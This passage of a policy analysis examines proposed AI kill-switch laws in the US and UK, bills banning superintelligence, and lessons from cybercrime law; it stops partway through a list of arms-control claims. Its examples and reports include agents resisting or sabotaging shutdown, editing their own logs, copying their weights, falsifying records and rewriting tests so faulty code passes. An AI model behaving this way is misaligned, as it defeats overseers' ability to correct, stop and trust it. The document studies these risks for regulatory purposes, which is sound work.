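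The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have 90 days to write rules for these companies. The companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't define the difference between shutting a system down and stopping it from running. Shutting it down can't mean deleting the model, because a company that receives a shutdown order would have to preserve the weights.

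The sponsors' announcement, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), also promises a duty to be able to throttle a system and a "graduated response framework", but the bill's text only requires the Secretary to consider these. If the Secretary adopted them, the operator of a hypothetical customer service agent that began issuing unauthorised refunds might first slow it down or limit its users, then disable its access to payments, then move clients to an earlier version, and only then suspend it or shut it down.

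A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", a term with four branches.

| Covered incident | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | An agent restarts itself after an engineer stops it |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | An agent that balances a power grid causes a long blackout |
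| The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | An agent edits the log of its own commands |
| A loss-of-control scenario | An agent obtains its own weights without permission |

A loss-of-control scenario occurs when a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission and subverting a shutdown mechanism.

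The figures for deaths and damage are much lower than those in SB 53, and three of the four branches require no harm, so officials could act before anyone is hurt. But the wording also covers very minor events. A programming agent told to repair a faulty program may instead rewrite the test so that the faulty program passes. Nobody intended that goal, so this is a loss of control if the wording is read literally. If it happened in one session in 100,000 and a company ran 10 million sessions a day, the company would have to send the government 100 reports a day.

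### Orders, appeals and fines

The House bill would give the government a narrower power than Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described, which was to shut down or slow models "that the government deems too dangerous". The Secretary must first determine, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must warn its users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied, and the government must verify this, for example by inspecting the site.

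A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill requires the Secretary to send Congress a report on each order, but sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for the order.

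Fines run up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules in general and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. For a company that earns $500 million a year from the system, the higher fine would equal a year's revenue after 25 days. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from it, or more than $20 million a day on average, could lose more by obeying the order than by paying the fine. The Secretary could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

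### The two incidents the sponsors cite

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and the June dispute over Anthropic's models, but the bill's text may not cover either.

The bill does not name the Hugging Face attack, though some accounts report that it does. The drafting stamp on its pages is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's first announcement. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said in a blog post, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, that the attack "occurred during an internal evaluation". By that description, OpenAI would not have had to report the attack, and the Secretary could not have issued an order.

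The government could reply that what the agents did outside the sandbox was not part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase. The government would also have to show an unintended goal or an act of concealment. The agents used unauthorised means, but they had been told to break into computers and were trying to pass their test, so it is arguable whether their goal was unintended. The government would have a stronger case for concealment, because the agents falsified records. Limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment would settle most of these questions.

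The June case is an even poorer match for the bill. Fable 5 did what Amazon's researchers asked once they had bypassed its safeguards, no one died, and the model hid nothing from its monitors. The bill is mainly about systems that act against their developer's wishes, whereas the Commerce Department was worried about people misusing one that follows instructions. A government with the same worry would still have to rely on export law.

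### Internal models and downloadable weights

The bill covers a company only if it makes "such technology" available to others, so it may not cover the unreleased research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. A court could read the phrase in two ways. If it refers to each model separately, a model that its developer uses only internally is exempt, however capable it is. If it refers to all the company's large systems together, OpenAI's sales of its public models would bring the research model under the bill. A laboratory that was funded by investors and released nothing would be exempt on either reading. SB 1047 avoided this problem by imposing its duty before training began.

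If the phrase applies to each model separately, most new products would also be exempt, because the $500 million must come from the previous calendar year. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it had no 2025 revenue and could not qualify before 2027. Anthropic had released a successor by then. The Secretary could fix this, because the bill requires yearly updates to its definitions of covered companies and systems.

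SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to the company's own servers, but the AI Kill Switch Act has no such exception for downloadable weights. It requires a covered company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity" from running. A company that sold access to its model and also published the weights could stop its own service, but not a copy on a server in another country. Unless the duty covers only the company's own servers, the company can't comply. The bill leaves this question to the Secretary, who must consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions.

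A developer that only published a model's weights would probably fall outside the bill, because a download is not much like a hosted service. But the bill can also apply to companies that host other developers' models. An American cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting a Chinese open-weight model would have to be able to switch it off for its own customers.

### The British clause on data centres

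British campaigners tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which was already before Parliament. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted the amendment with a campaign group, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and 11 other MPs from several parties signed it. The argument for it in a June debate on emergencies was that Britain could not "pull the plug" if an AI system attacked the country or took over its data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

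UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State power to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important network or information system, that an AI system deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

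The clause would have required data centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the cause and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would have been a criminal offence, and officials could have closed the premises or turned systems off themselves.

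ControlAI suggested that the clause could become the first legal definition of superintelligence. The term appears only in a list of subjects for the government's six-monthly reports, so the definition would not have affected when ministers could act.

Like the American bill, the clause dealt poorly with unreleased models. An AI system counted as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or the providers of essential services, could use it. A research model that escaped from a British data centre would not have met that test, even though the operator's duties extended to data centres used for training.

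The Commons debated the clause on June 16, 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The clause evidently was not added to the bill, because Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

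The UK government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" on September 11. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*). The government's reason, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if it stayed available elsewhere or if others built the same thing abroad.

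That objection is strong when an attack is run from servers in Virginia, which a British order would not reach. It is weaker if the system is running in Slough, or if the danger comes from a British power company's own AI. In those cases a domestic switch could stop the immediate harm, even if other systems remained available abroad.

In October the government proposed its own clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to come later. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) says it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

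In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps. It also noted that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. In December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

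### Who decides, and for how long

The American and British texts give the decision to different people and surround it with different checks.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI Kill Switch Act (introduced) | British clause (rejected by the government) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a working switch | Developers and large computing clusters | Companies earning $500 million from the system | Data centre operators |
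| Who can decide to use it | The developer | The company or the Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of State |
| When the government can order it | No such power | After a covered incident | On reasonable grounds to believe AI has helped cause a catastrophic risk |
| Checks on the government | Not applicable | Reconsideration, appeals court, report to Congress | Report to Parliament within seven days, then a debate. High Court review if officials step in to enforce |

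Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does name a decision-maker and a trigger. But almost any unintended goal can count as a loss of control, so the trigger gives the Secretary wide discretion, limited mainly by the word "proportionate".

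A power that broad is open to political misuse. After Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, a company in conflict with an administration could reasonably fear an official who can suspend its main product before hearing its objections.

The sponsors reply that the government already has the power and uses it without rules. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and Lieu wants a "clear authority and process". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued similarly in June that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The bill would supply such a framework for the incidents it covers. But it amends only the Homeland Security Act, so an official who found its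 process inconvenient could still try a letter under the export rules.

Congress considered a similar power in 2010, when Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed letting the president declare a cyber emergency and impose measures on critical infrastructure. Critics called it an internet kill switch, and the name stuck after Egypt's government cut off its citizens' internet access during the protests of January 2011. The sponsors then added a sentence denying the president any authority to shut down the internet, but the bill never passed. Its emergency measures would have expired after 30 days unless the president renewed them. A similar limit in the AI Kill Switch Act would make the government justify a long shutdown every month, and would do little to hinder it in a real emergency.

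### Services that depend on the model

A shutdown also cuts off everyone who was using the system properly. If a hospital uses a model to sort incoming test results, a shutdown order leaves its staff with no system to sort them. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this as a business continuity problem. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), makes the most extreme version of this argument.

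Shutting down a whole data centre is cruder than shutting down a model, because every unrelated business with servers there loses them too. It may also fail to stop the model. A-Team Insight points out that an AI application may depend on several companies and regions, so a domestic order could shut down one part while the model or its backup ran elsewhere. For example, if a cloud company runs the same model in London, Dublin and Frankfurt and the London data centre is shut down, the company's ordinary failover software may send the traffic to Dublin within seconds.

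The American bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving an operation to a backup or an earlier version. But a company can move its customers to a backup only if one has been prepared. In evidence on the British bill, PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued that operators without a fallback have an incentive to keep a compromised system running, and that the law should require fallbacks before a crisis. Montana's legislators deleted a roughly equivalent requirement, the yearly fallback test, from their 2025 bill.

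Another opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, argues that mandatory switches would themselves endanger infrastructure. The Clipper chip was a 1993 American encryption device designed so that the government would hold a copy of every key. A researcher found a way around the key system the next year, and hardly anyone bought the chip. The comparison is only partly fair, because under the AI Kill Switch Act the company keeps the switch and the government sends it an order, so there is no official key to steal. But any control that can stop a widely used model is worth attacking, and the bill sets no security standard for it. The British clause is closer to the Clipper design because it gives a minister a dedicated line to every data centre.

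Supporters answer the economic objection by arguing that shutdown duties would help AI businesses. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues in the sponsors' announcement that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", since customers will trust systems that somebody can stop. That is plausible for a bank choosing an agent to move money, but the same bank might hesitate to build on a model that an official could switch off without notice.

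### Systems that resist

A shutdown duty is most useful if it works on a system that is trying to avoid being shut down. In controlled tests, some models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down, even after being instructed to allow it. The tests were artificial, so they don't show how often a deployed system would do the same, but they make it risky to assume that a switch will work just because it exists.

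Whether an off switch works depends on where it is and whether the agent has copied itself elsewhere. An agent may be able to disable a stop command that runs as a program on a computer it can modify. The agent's abilities matter much less if the switch cuts power or network connections and is on equipment the agent can't reach. An agent that has already copied its weights to a rented server keeps running there after the original service is stopped.

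The AI Kill Switch Act sets no requirements on any of this. Its agency would have 180 days after enactment to publish standards for shutting systems down, twice as long as the Secretary has to write the binding rules, and the standards would be voluntary. The Act would not require companies to practise shutdowns. The British clause would have required regular exercises, but these would have tested whether a data centre could receive and carry out an order, not whether a model would resist one. Under a stricter rule, inspectors could order an unannounced shutdown of a test copy of a model that had been given a reason to avoid being shut down, and time how long the company took to stop every instance.

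## Making superintelligence a crime, and what cybercrime law has achieved

A shutdown duty lets a company build a dangerous system as long as someone can stop it. Two bills introduced in September 2026, one in Washington and one in London, would instead make it a crime to build superintelligence. The word usually means AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks, but the British bill defines it by what a system could do to the state. Neither bill has become law.

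### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill's definition covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's summary from earlier in the month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had a wider definition that included systems that only match human performance and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

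The first part doesn't specify which humans a model is compared with. Some models already outscore the average adult on most written tests, but a model that outperformed the best specialists in most fields would be far more capable. A court would have to choose between these readings before it could convict anyone, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

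Casar said the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A precursor is a measurable input or ability that the law restricts because it leads towards a prohibited system. The bill's examples include being able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. But Stan reports that the sponsors' summary treats the last of these as a warning sign. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records in July, so a ban on every system that can deceive people would cover models already in use, while a list of warning signs would only subject them to closer inspection.

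The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system, and any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

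This gives the president a good deal of control over how long the pause lasts. An administration that disliked the new department could leave its posts empty, but that would keep the pause in force. "Fully staffed" is an odd condition, since large agencies nearly always have vacancies.

People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors describe the prison term as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but since 2004 federal law has set a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority.

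Some AI company employees support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British shutdown clause, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. The second reading was due on November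 13, and the bill does not appear to have advanced since.

The fullest version is ControlAI's draft from May, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Its definition of superintelligence is almost word for word the same as the one Pinsent Masons quotes from Sobel's bill, though other details may have changed. A system counts as superintelligence if it can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

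The definition doesn't mention human intelligence, so a hacking agent that could disable police radios and military networks might qualify even if it couldn't write a decent essay, while a program that could only prove theorems might not, even if it did so better than any mathematician.

Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat an army, so the draft also restricts three kinds of precursor.

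| Precursor | What it covers | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power designed for AI. Ministers can add others | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much they use and, if known, for what |
| Skills | Being able to break into computers, manipulate people into serious harm, obtain money or develop dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers must take official precautions against improving these skills |
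| Accelerants | Getting AI to do a substantial part of AI research with little human direction | A crime in itself |

The draft would make it an offence to develop a superintelligence, or help to develop one, intentionally or with "reckless disregard" for the risk. A person is reckless if they ignored a substantial risk, or failed to consider it properly, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. The draft presumes a substantial risk once the work has materially improved a precursor skill. A developer who has skipped a relevant official precaution counts as reckless unless there is evidence to the contrary.

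Courts would also have to consider any extra precautions a developer took, but not those meant to manage a superintelligence once it exists. A reliable off switch would therefore not help show that a developer acted responsibly, though it could reduce the sentence.

The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would have to confiscate the model and normally order its destruction. Anyone who took part in the work would also be guilty, unless they could show that they did not intend to, could not reasonably have known what the work was, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who understood the project could therefore not use this defence. The draft would require ministers to set up schemes to protect whistleblowers and reduce the liability of people who report themselves.

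### Banning the result or the steps towards it

Criminal law often defines an offence by its outcome. For example, a driver commits the offence of causing death by dangerous driving only if someone dies, however reckless the driving was. Defining an offence this way is fair to people whose conduct turns out to be harmless, and lawmakers don't need to predict every way of causing the harm.

Waiting until a crime is complete suits superintelligence badly, because under the British definition the finished system can defeat the police, who may then be unable to stop it. Prosecutors could charge an attempt earlier, but in English law they would have to prove that the developer intended the prohibited result. Some AI companies openly say they are pursuing superintelligence, but they don't mean a system that can overpower the army, and a jury would probably believe that they don't.

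Precursor offences let the authorities act earlier, and drug law gives some idea of how well they work. In 1995 American authorities shut down two large suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia, in *The War on Drugs* (2009), found that the price of the drug tripled and related hospital admissions fell by half. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and admissions were close to their old level within 18 months, as producers found other supplies.

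Like those chemicals, computing power comes from a limited number of suppliers who can keep a list of their customers. A skill is much harder to control, because training a model to write better software usually also makes it better at breaking into software, whether or not its developers want that. The draft addresses this by requiring ministers to regulate abilities that carry over into a precursor skill, but that rule could cover most of programming.

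A precursor offence also punishes people whose work would never have led to the outcome, which is hard to justify when the maximum sentence is life. The list of precursors will go out of date too. The draft lets ministers add new skills with Parliament's approval, so they could widen a very serious crime without a new act. MPs could vote on such a change but not amend it.

A narrower option is to criminalise the misuse of models for harm, which the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists among five approaches that Britain may need. This would fit ordinary criminal law better, because the offender has a harmful purpose, but it would not cover a developer who builds a dangerous system with good intentions.

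### A model that finds software flaws for defenders

Suppose a British company trains an agent to find security flaws in hospital software so that the hospitals can repair them. To check that a flaw is real, the agent breaks into a test copy of the system. The hospitals have agreed to this, and the agent never accesses anything else.

Existing law has no difficulty with the case. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes unauthorised access, and the hospitals have authorised it.

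The draft bill covers what the agent could do if somebody used it on a system without permission. The first precursor skill is gaining unauthorised access independently, and an agent that can break into the test copy can probably break into the original. Work designed to materially improve that skill counts as helping to develop a superintelligence, so the company's staff could face life imprisonment even though their product is nowhere near able to defeat the state.

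The company would reply that it designed the training to improve defence. The draft rules out some versions of that argument, because intending to produce benefits or doing research for another purpose is not a legal defence. If a court accepted that the company had not set out to improve an attacking skill, the prosecution could argue recklessness instead. The court would presume a substantial risk from the improvement itself, and the case would then depend on whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead and whether the company had followed the official precautions.

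A simpler tool that only marked suspicious lines of code and left the rest to a person might not be covered, because it would not have the skill "independently". The draft would therefore push defenders towards weaker tools while attackers abroad used stronger ones. Government work could face the same problem, because the relevant parts of the draft bind the Crown. The government's National Cyber Security Centre is leading Cyber Shield, a national project for AI-enabled defence that the AI minister describes in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026).

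An exception for licensed security work would solve much of this, but the draft has none. It only requires the precautions to be proportionate to the risk.

### A laboratory where AI does the research

Suppose a London laboratory runs 300 research agents overnight. A scientist gives them a broad goal, such as making the next model learn from less data. The agents choose the experiments, write the code and use each result to plan the next step.

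This comes close to the draft's description of an accelerant, and intentionally engaging in an accelerant would carry the same penalties as building a superintelligence. Prosecutors would not need to show that the work was likely to produce superintelligence. The draft has no exception for work already under way, so the laboratory would have only the three months between the draft becoming law and taking effect to reorganise.

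The laboratory could keep its agents and stay outside the offence if the scientist approved each agent's plan before it ran. The draft applies only to AI that acts with "material autonomy", which means that the system influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and that no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

But that approval might mean very little, since a scientist who read 300 plans in four hours would have 48 seconds for each. For precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The passage on accelerants has no such wording, so a quick click might count as approval. Adding it would fix this, although courts would then have to decide how much attention approval requires, as they do with automated decisions under the GDPR.

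The laboratory could also avoid the law by moving abroad, because the draft covers an activity only if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens in Britain. Renting computers in Norway might not be enough if the managers stayed in London, but moving the whole team would be.

### The case against a ban

Andy Burnham's government opposed Sobel's bill from the start, saying it was not the "right approach" while it explored narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to change his mind. They included 15 former ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

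Narayan set out the government's thinking in Parliament the day before the bill appeared, but did not mention the bill. He said existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" the summer's incidents with AI agents. He also argued that no country could deal with these risks alone, and that Britain should develop advanced AI instead of watching others do so. The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on biological risks from AI and one on responding to incidents involving agents.

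This is a good argument for better security, but it is less relevant to superintelligence. Sobel's bill is about systems more capable than the people guarding them, and Narayan accepts that containment techniques will have to improve as models do. He describes a failure to keep up as a significant risk to the public.

In the United States, the main objection is competition with China. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, and its sponsors would also use export controls to hold back superintelligence abroad. But the American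 pause would begin at once, whether or not China had agreed to one.

Some people who share the sponsors' fears also have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously but said a "more measured approach" was necessary.

Supporters answer that voluntary restraint has failed. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes past promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to halt or pause development if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep them. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel concedes that his bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, but hopes it will force the government to face the problem before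 Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Draft treaties to ban superintelligence worldwide already exist.

### The Morris worm

Criminal law has dealt before with software that escaped its author's control. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, on the early internet. Morris did not want to damage anything, and he designed the worm to check whether it was already running on each computer. An administrator could have blocked it by making a computer always report that it was, so Morris had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven.

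That was far too often, and copies piled up until the computers slowed down or crashed. A common estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but it had clogged the network and the message arrived too late to help.

Morris was among the first people convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. He argued on appeal that he had never intended to cause damage, but the court held in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that the prosecution only had to prove that he intended to access the computers without authorisation. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

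The ruling helps only where somebody intended the access, so it would not settle who is to blame for the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators later added offences that don't require an intention to cause harm. Congress covered reckless damage by harmful programs in 1994. Since 2015, a person in Britain who knowingly commits an unauthorised act on a computer, and is reckless about whether it seriously damages national security, can get a life sentence. Sobel's bill also combines recklessness with life imprisonment, but it is new in that the developer need not have done anything unauthorised.

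Convictions did not stop worms. Slammer, the worm that disabled a safety display at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2003, infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes, and nobody has publicly identified its author. Large worm outbreaks became less common later that decade, but Microsoft had started switching on the Windows firewall by default in 2004 and many criminals had moved to quieter programs that made money, so it is hard to credit the law with much of the decline.

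### How crime treaties work

In May 2000 a worm that spread through emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" infected millions of computers worldwide. Investigators traced it to Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila. The Philippines had no law against releasing such a program, so prosecutors tried to use a law on credit card fraud, but they dropped the case. The country passed a hacking law that June, but it could not be applied retroactively. The United States could not have him extradited either, because extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

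The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, is meant to prevent such cases. It has been in force since July 2004, and about 80 countries have joined. China and Russia have not. Its members accept three main duties:

- **Common offences.** Each country must make the same basic acts a crime, including illegal access to computers, interference with data and obstruction of a computer system.
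- **Extradition.** These offences must be extraditable between members if both countries punish them with at least a year in prison. A country that refuses to hand over its own citizen must, if asked, consider prosecuting that person itself.
- **Shared evidence.** Internet companies may delete their records within weeks, so one country can ask another to have data preserved before the formal request arrives. Every member keeps a contact point open day and night.

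The two superintelligence bills would fit poorly into such a system because they define their offences differently, which would matter more than a difference in sentences. Suppose a manager trains a hacking agent in London that meets the British definition, and then flies to New York. The American definition of superintelligence covers only systems that beat humans in most tasks or could disempower humanity. If the agent falls outside that definition, a request for extradition could fail even if both bills had become law.

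### What the Budapest Convention achieved

In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (2017), Hui, Kim and Wang tried to measure the convention's effect on denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a website or network with traffic until it stops working. Victims often don't report these attacks, so police figures are a poor measure of how often they happen.

The researchers instead used a side effect of the attacks. Many attackers forge random return addresses on their traffic, and the victim's computer automatically replies to those addresses. Some replies go to addresses that nobody uses, where researchers can record them and work out who is under attack. The sample covered attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Countries began enforcing the convention at different times, so the researchers could compare countries already enforcing it with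 countries that were not.

Enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. There was no similar effect in countries that enforced it but had made a formal reservation limiting their duties on international cooperation. This suggests that creating a new offence does little by itself, and that attackers respond to the chance that police in different countries will work together.

Hui, Kim and Wang also found that some attacks moved to other countries, which can make the convention look more effective than it was. For example, if two countries each had 1,000 attacks and 60 moved from the one that joined the convention to the other, the member would have 11% fewer attacks than its neighbour (940 against 1,060), although the total had not changed. Displacement probably doesn't account for the whole effect, but the worldwide reduction must have been smaller than the national figures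 suggest. However, the study also found that enforcement became more effective as more countries took part.

The data are old and cover only attacks with forged addresses. They also show only a small change in a problem that has since grown much larger. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, blocked about 21 million denial-of-service attacks in 2024, 53% more than the year before.

Later work on police action found stronger effects that did not last. Collier and colleagues' *Booting the Booters* (2019) studied websites that sell such attacks to anyone for a few dollars. When the FBI closed 15 of these sites in December 2018, attacks fell for about ten weeks. Search advertisements, a cheaper measure, may have worked longer. Britain's National Crime Agency bought ads warning young people that the attacks were illegal, and during the campaign attacks on British targets stopped growing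 while those on American targets kept rising.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

The UN General Assembly adopted a wider treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. More than 60 countries, including China, Russia and Britain but not the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. That does not appear to have happened, so the treaty is not in force as of December 2026.

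The treaty's common offences and extradition rules are much like those of the Budapest Convention. It also requires countries to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups object that a government could use this to pursue critics, since each country decides which offences carry such sentences.

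The same provision could apply to superintelligence, since the maximum sentences in both bills are well above four years. If Britain passed its bill and the treaty took effect, Britain could ask China for a laboratory's emails or records of computer use. China could refuse if building superintelligence was not a crime there. The treaty would not require China to extradite anyone, because its extradition duty covers only the treaty's own offences.

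### Where the comparison with crime breaks down

AI developers are easier to deter than hackers in one respect. A hacker can hide behind a false address, but a company that trains the largest models has a headquarters, hundreds of staff and a large electricity bill. Its managers have careers and families, and many would probably give up a project that might put them in prison.

Research on ordinary crime has generally found that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence. If that applies to AI, the most useful parts of the British draft are its measures for detecting offences, and the life sentence that attracted the headlines would add little without them. Suppliers of computing power would have to report customers they suspected of an offence. Inspectors could test a company's systems without letting the company see the results, which would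 make it harder to train a model to pass the test.

Criminal penalties deter people much less when a foreign government protects them. The United States charged a North Korean programmer over the 2017 WannaCry worm, which hit British hospitals, and six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included NotPetya, an even more destructive program released the same year. None of them has stood trial. A state that secretly built a superintelligence would probably not hand over its scientists, and criminal law cannot restrain a system that has already escaped.

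The largest difference between cybercrime law and a superintelligence ban is how many offences society can tolerate. Cybercrime law can be worthwhile even while millions of attacks continue, because each does limited damage and the victims usually recover. Supporters of a superintelligence ban fear a single event from which nobody recovers. If, for example, ten laboratories each had an independent 30% chance of building superintelligence within a decade, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 97%. A law that persuaded five of them to stop would be a great success by the standards of cybercrime, but the chance would still be 83%. If nine stopped, it would still be 30%.

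These figures depend on the laboratories being independent of one another. If the companies are racing, a law that stopped most of them might also lead the rest to slow down, which would reduce the remaining risk. The risk would be larger if the researchers who lost their jobs joined the laboratories that were still working, as some denial-of-service attackers moved to other countries.

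## Treaties for AI modelled on arms control

A criminal ban in one country can't reach a laboratory that another government runs in secret. Many supporters of a halt to the most advanced AI therefore want a treaty as well, and their drafts borrow heavily from nuclear and naval arms control. The argument for doing so rests on five claims:

1. Something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, identifies the dangerous systems.
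2. Whatever inspectors count is scarce and hard to hide.
3. Each side would rather see everyone stop than see everyone race.
4. Inspectors would catch a cheat before the cheating paid off.
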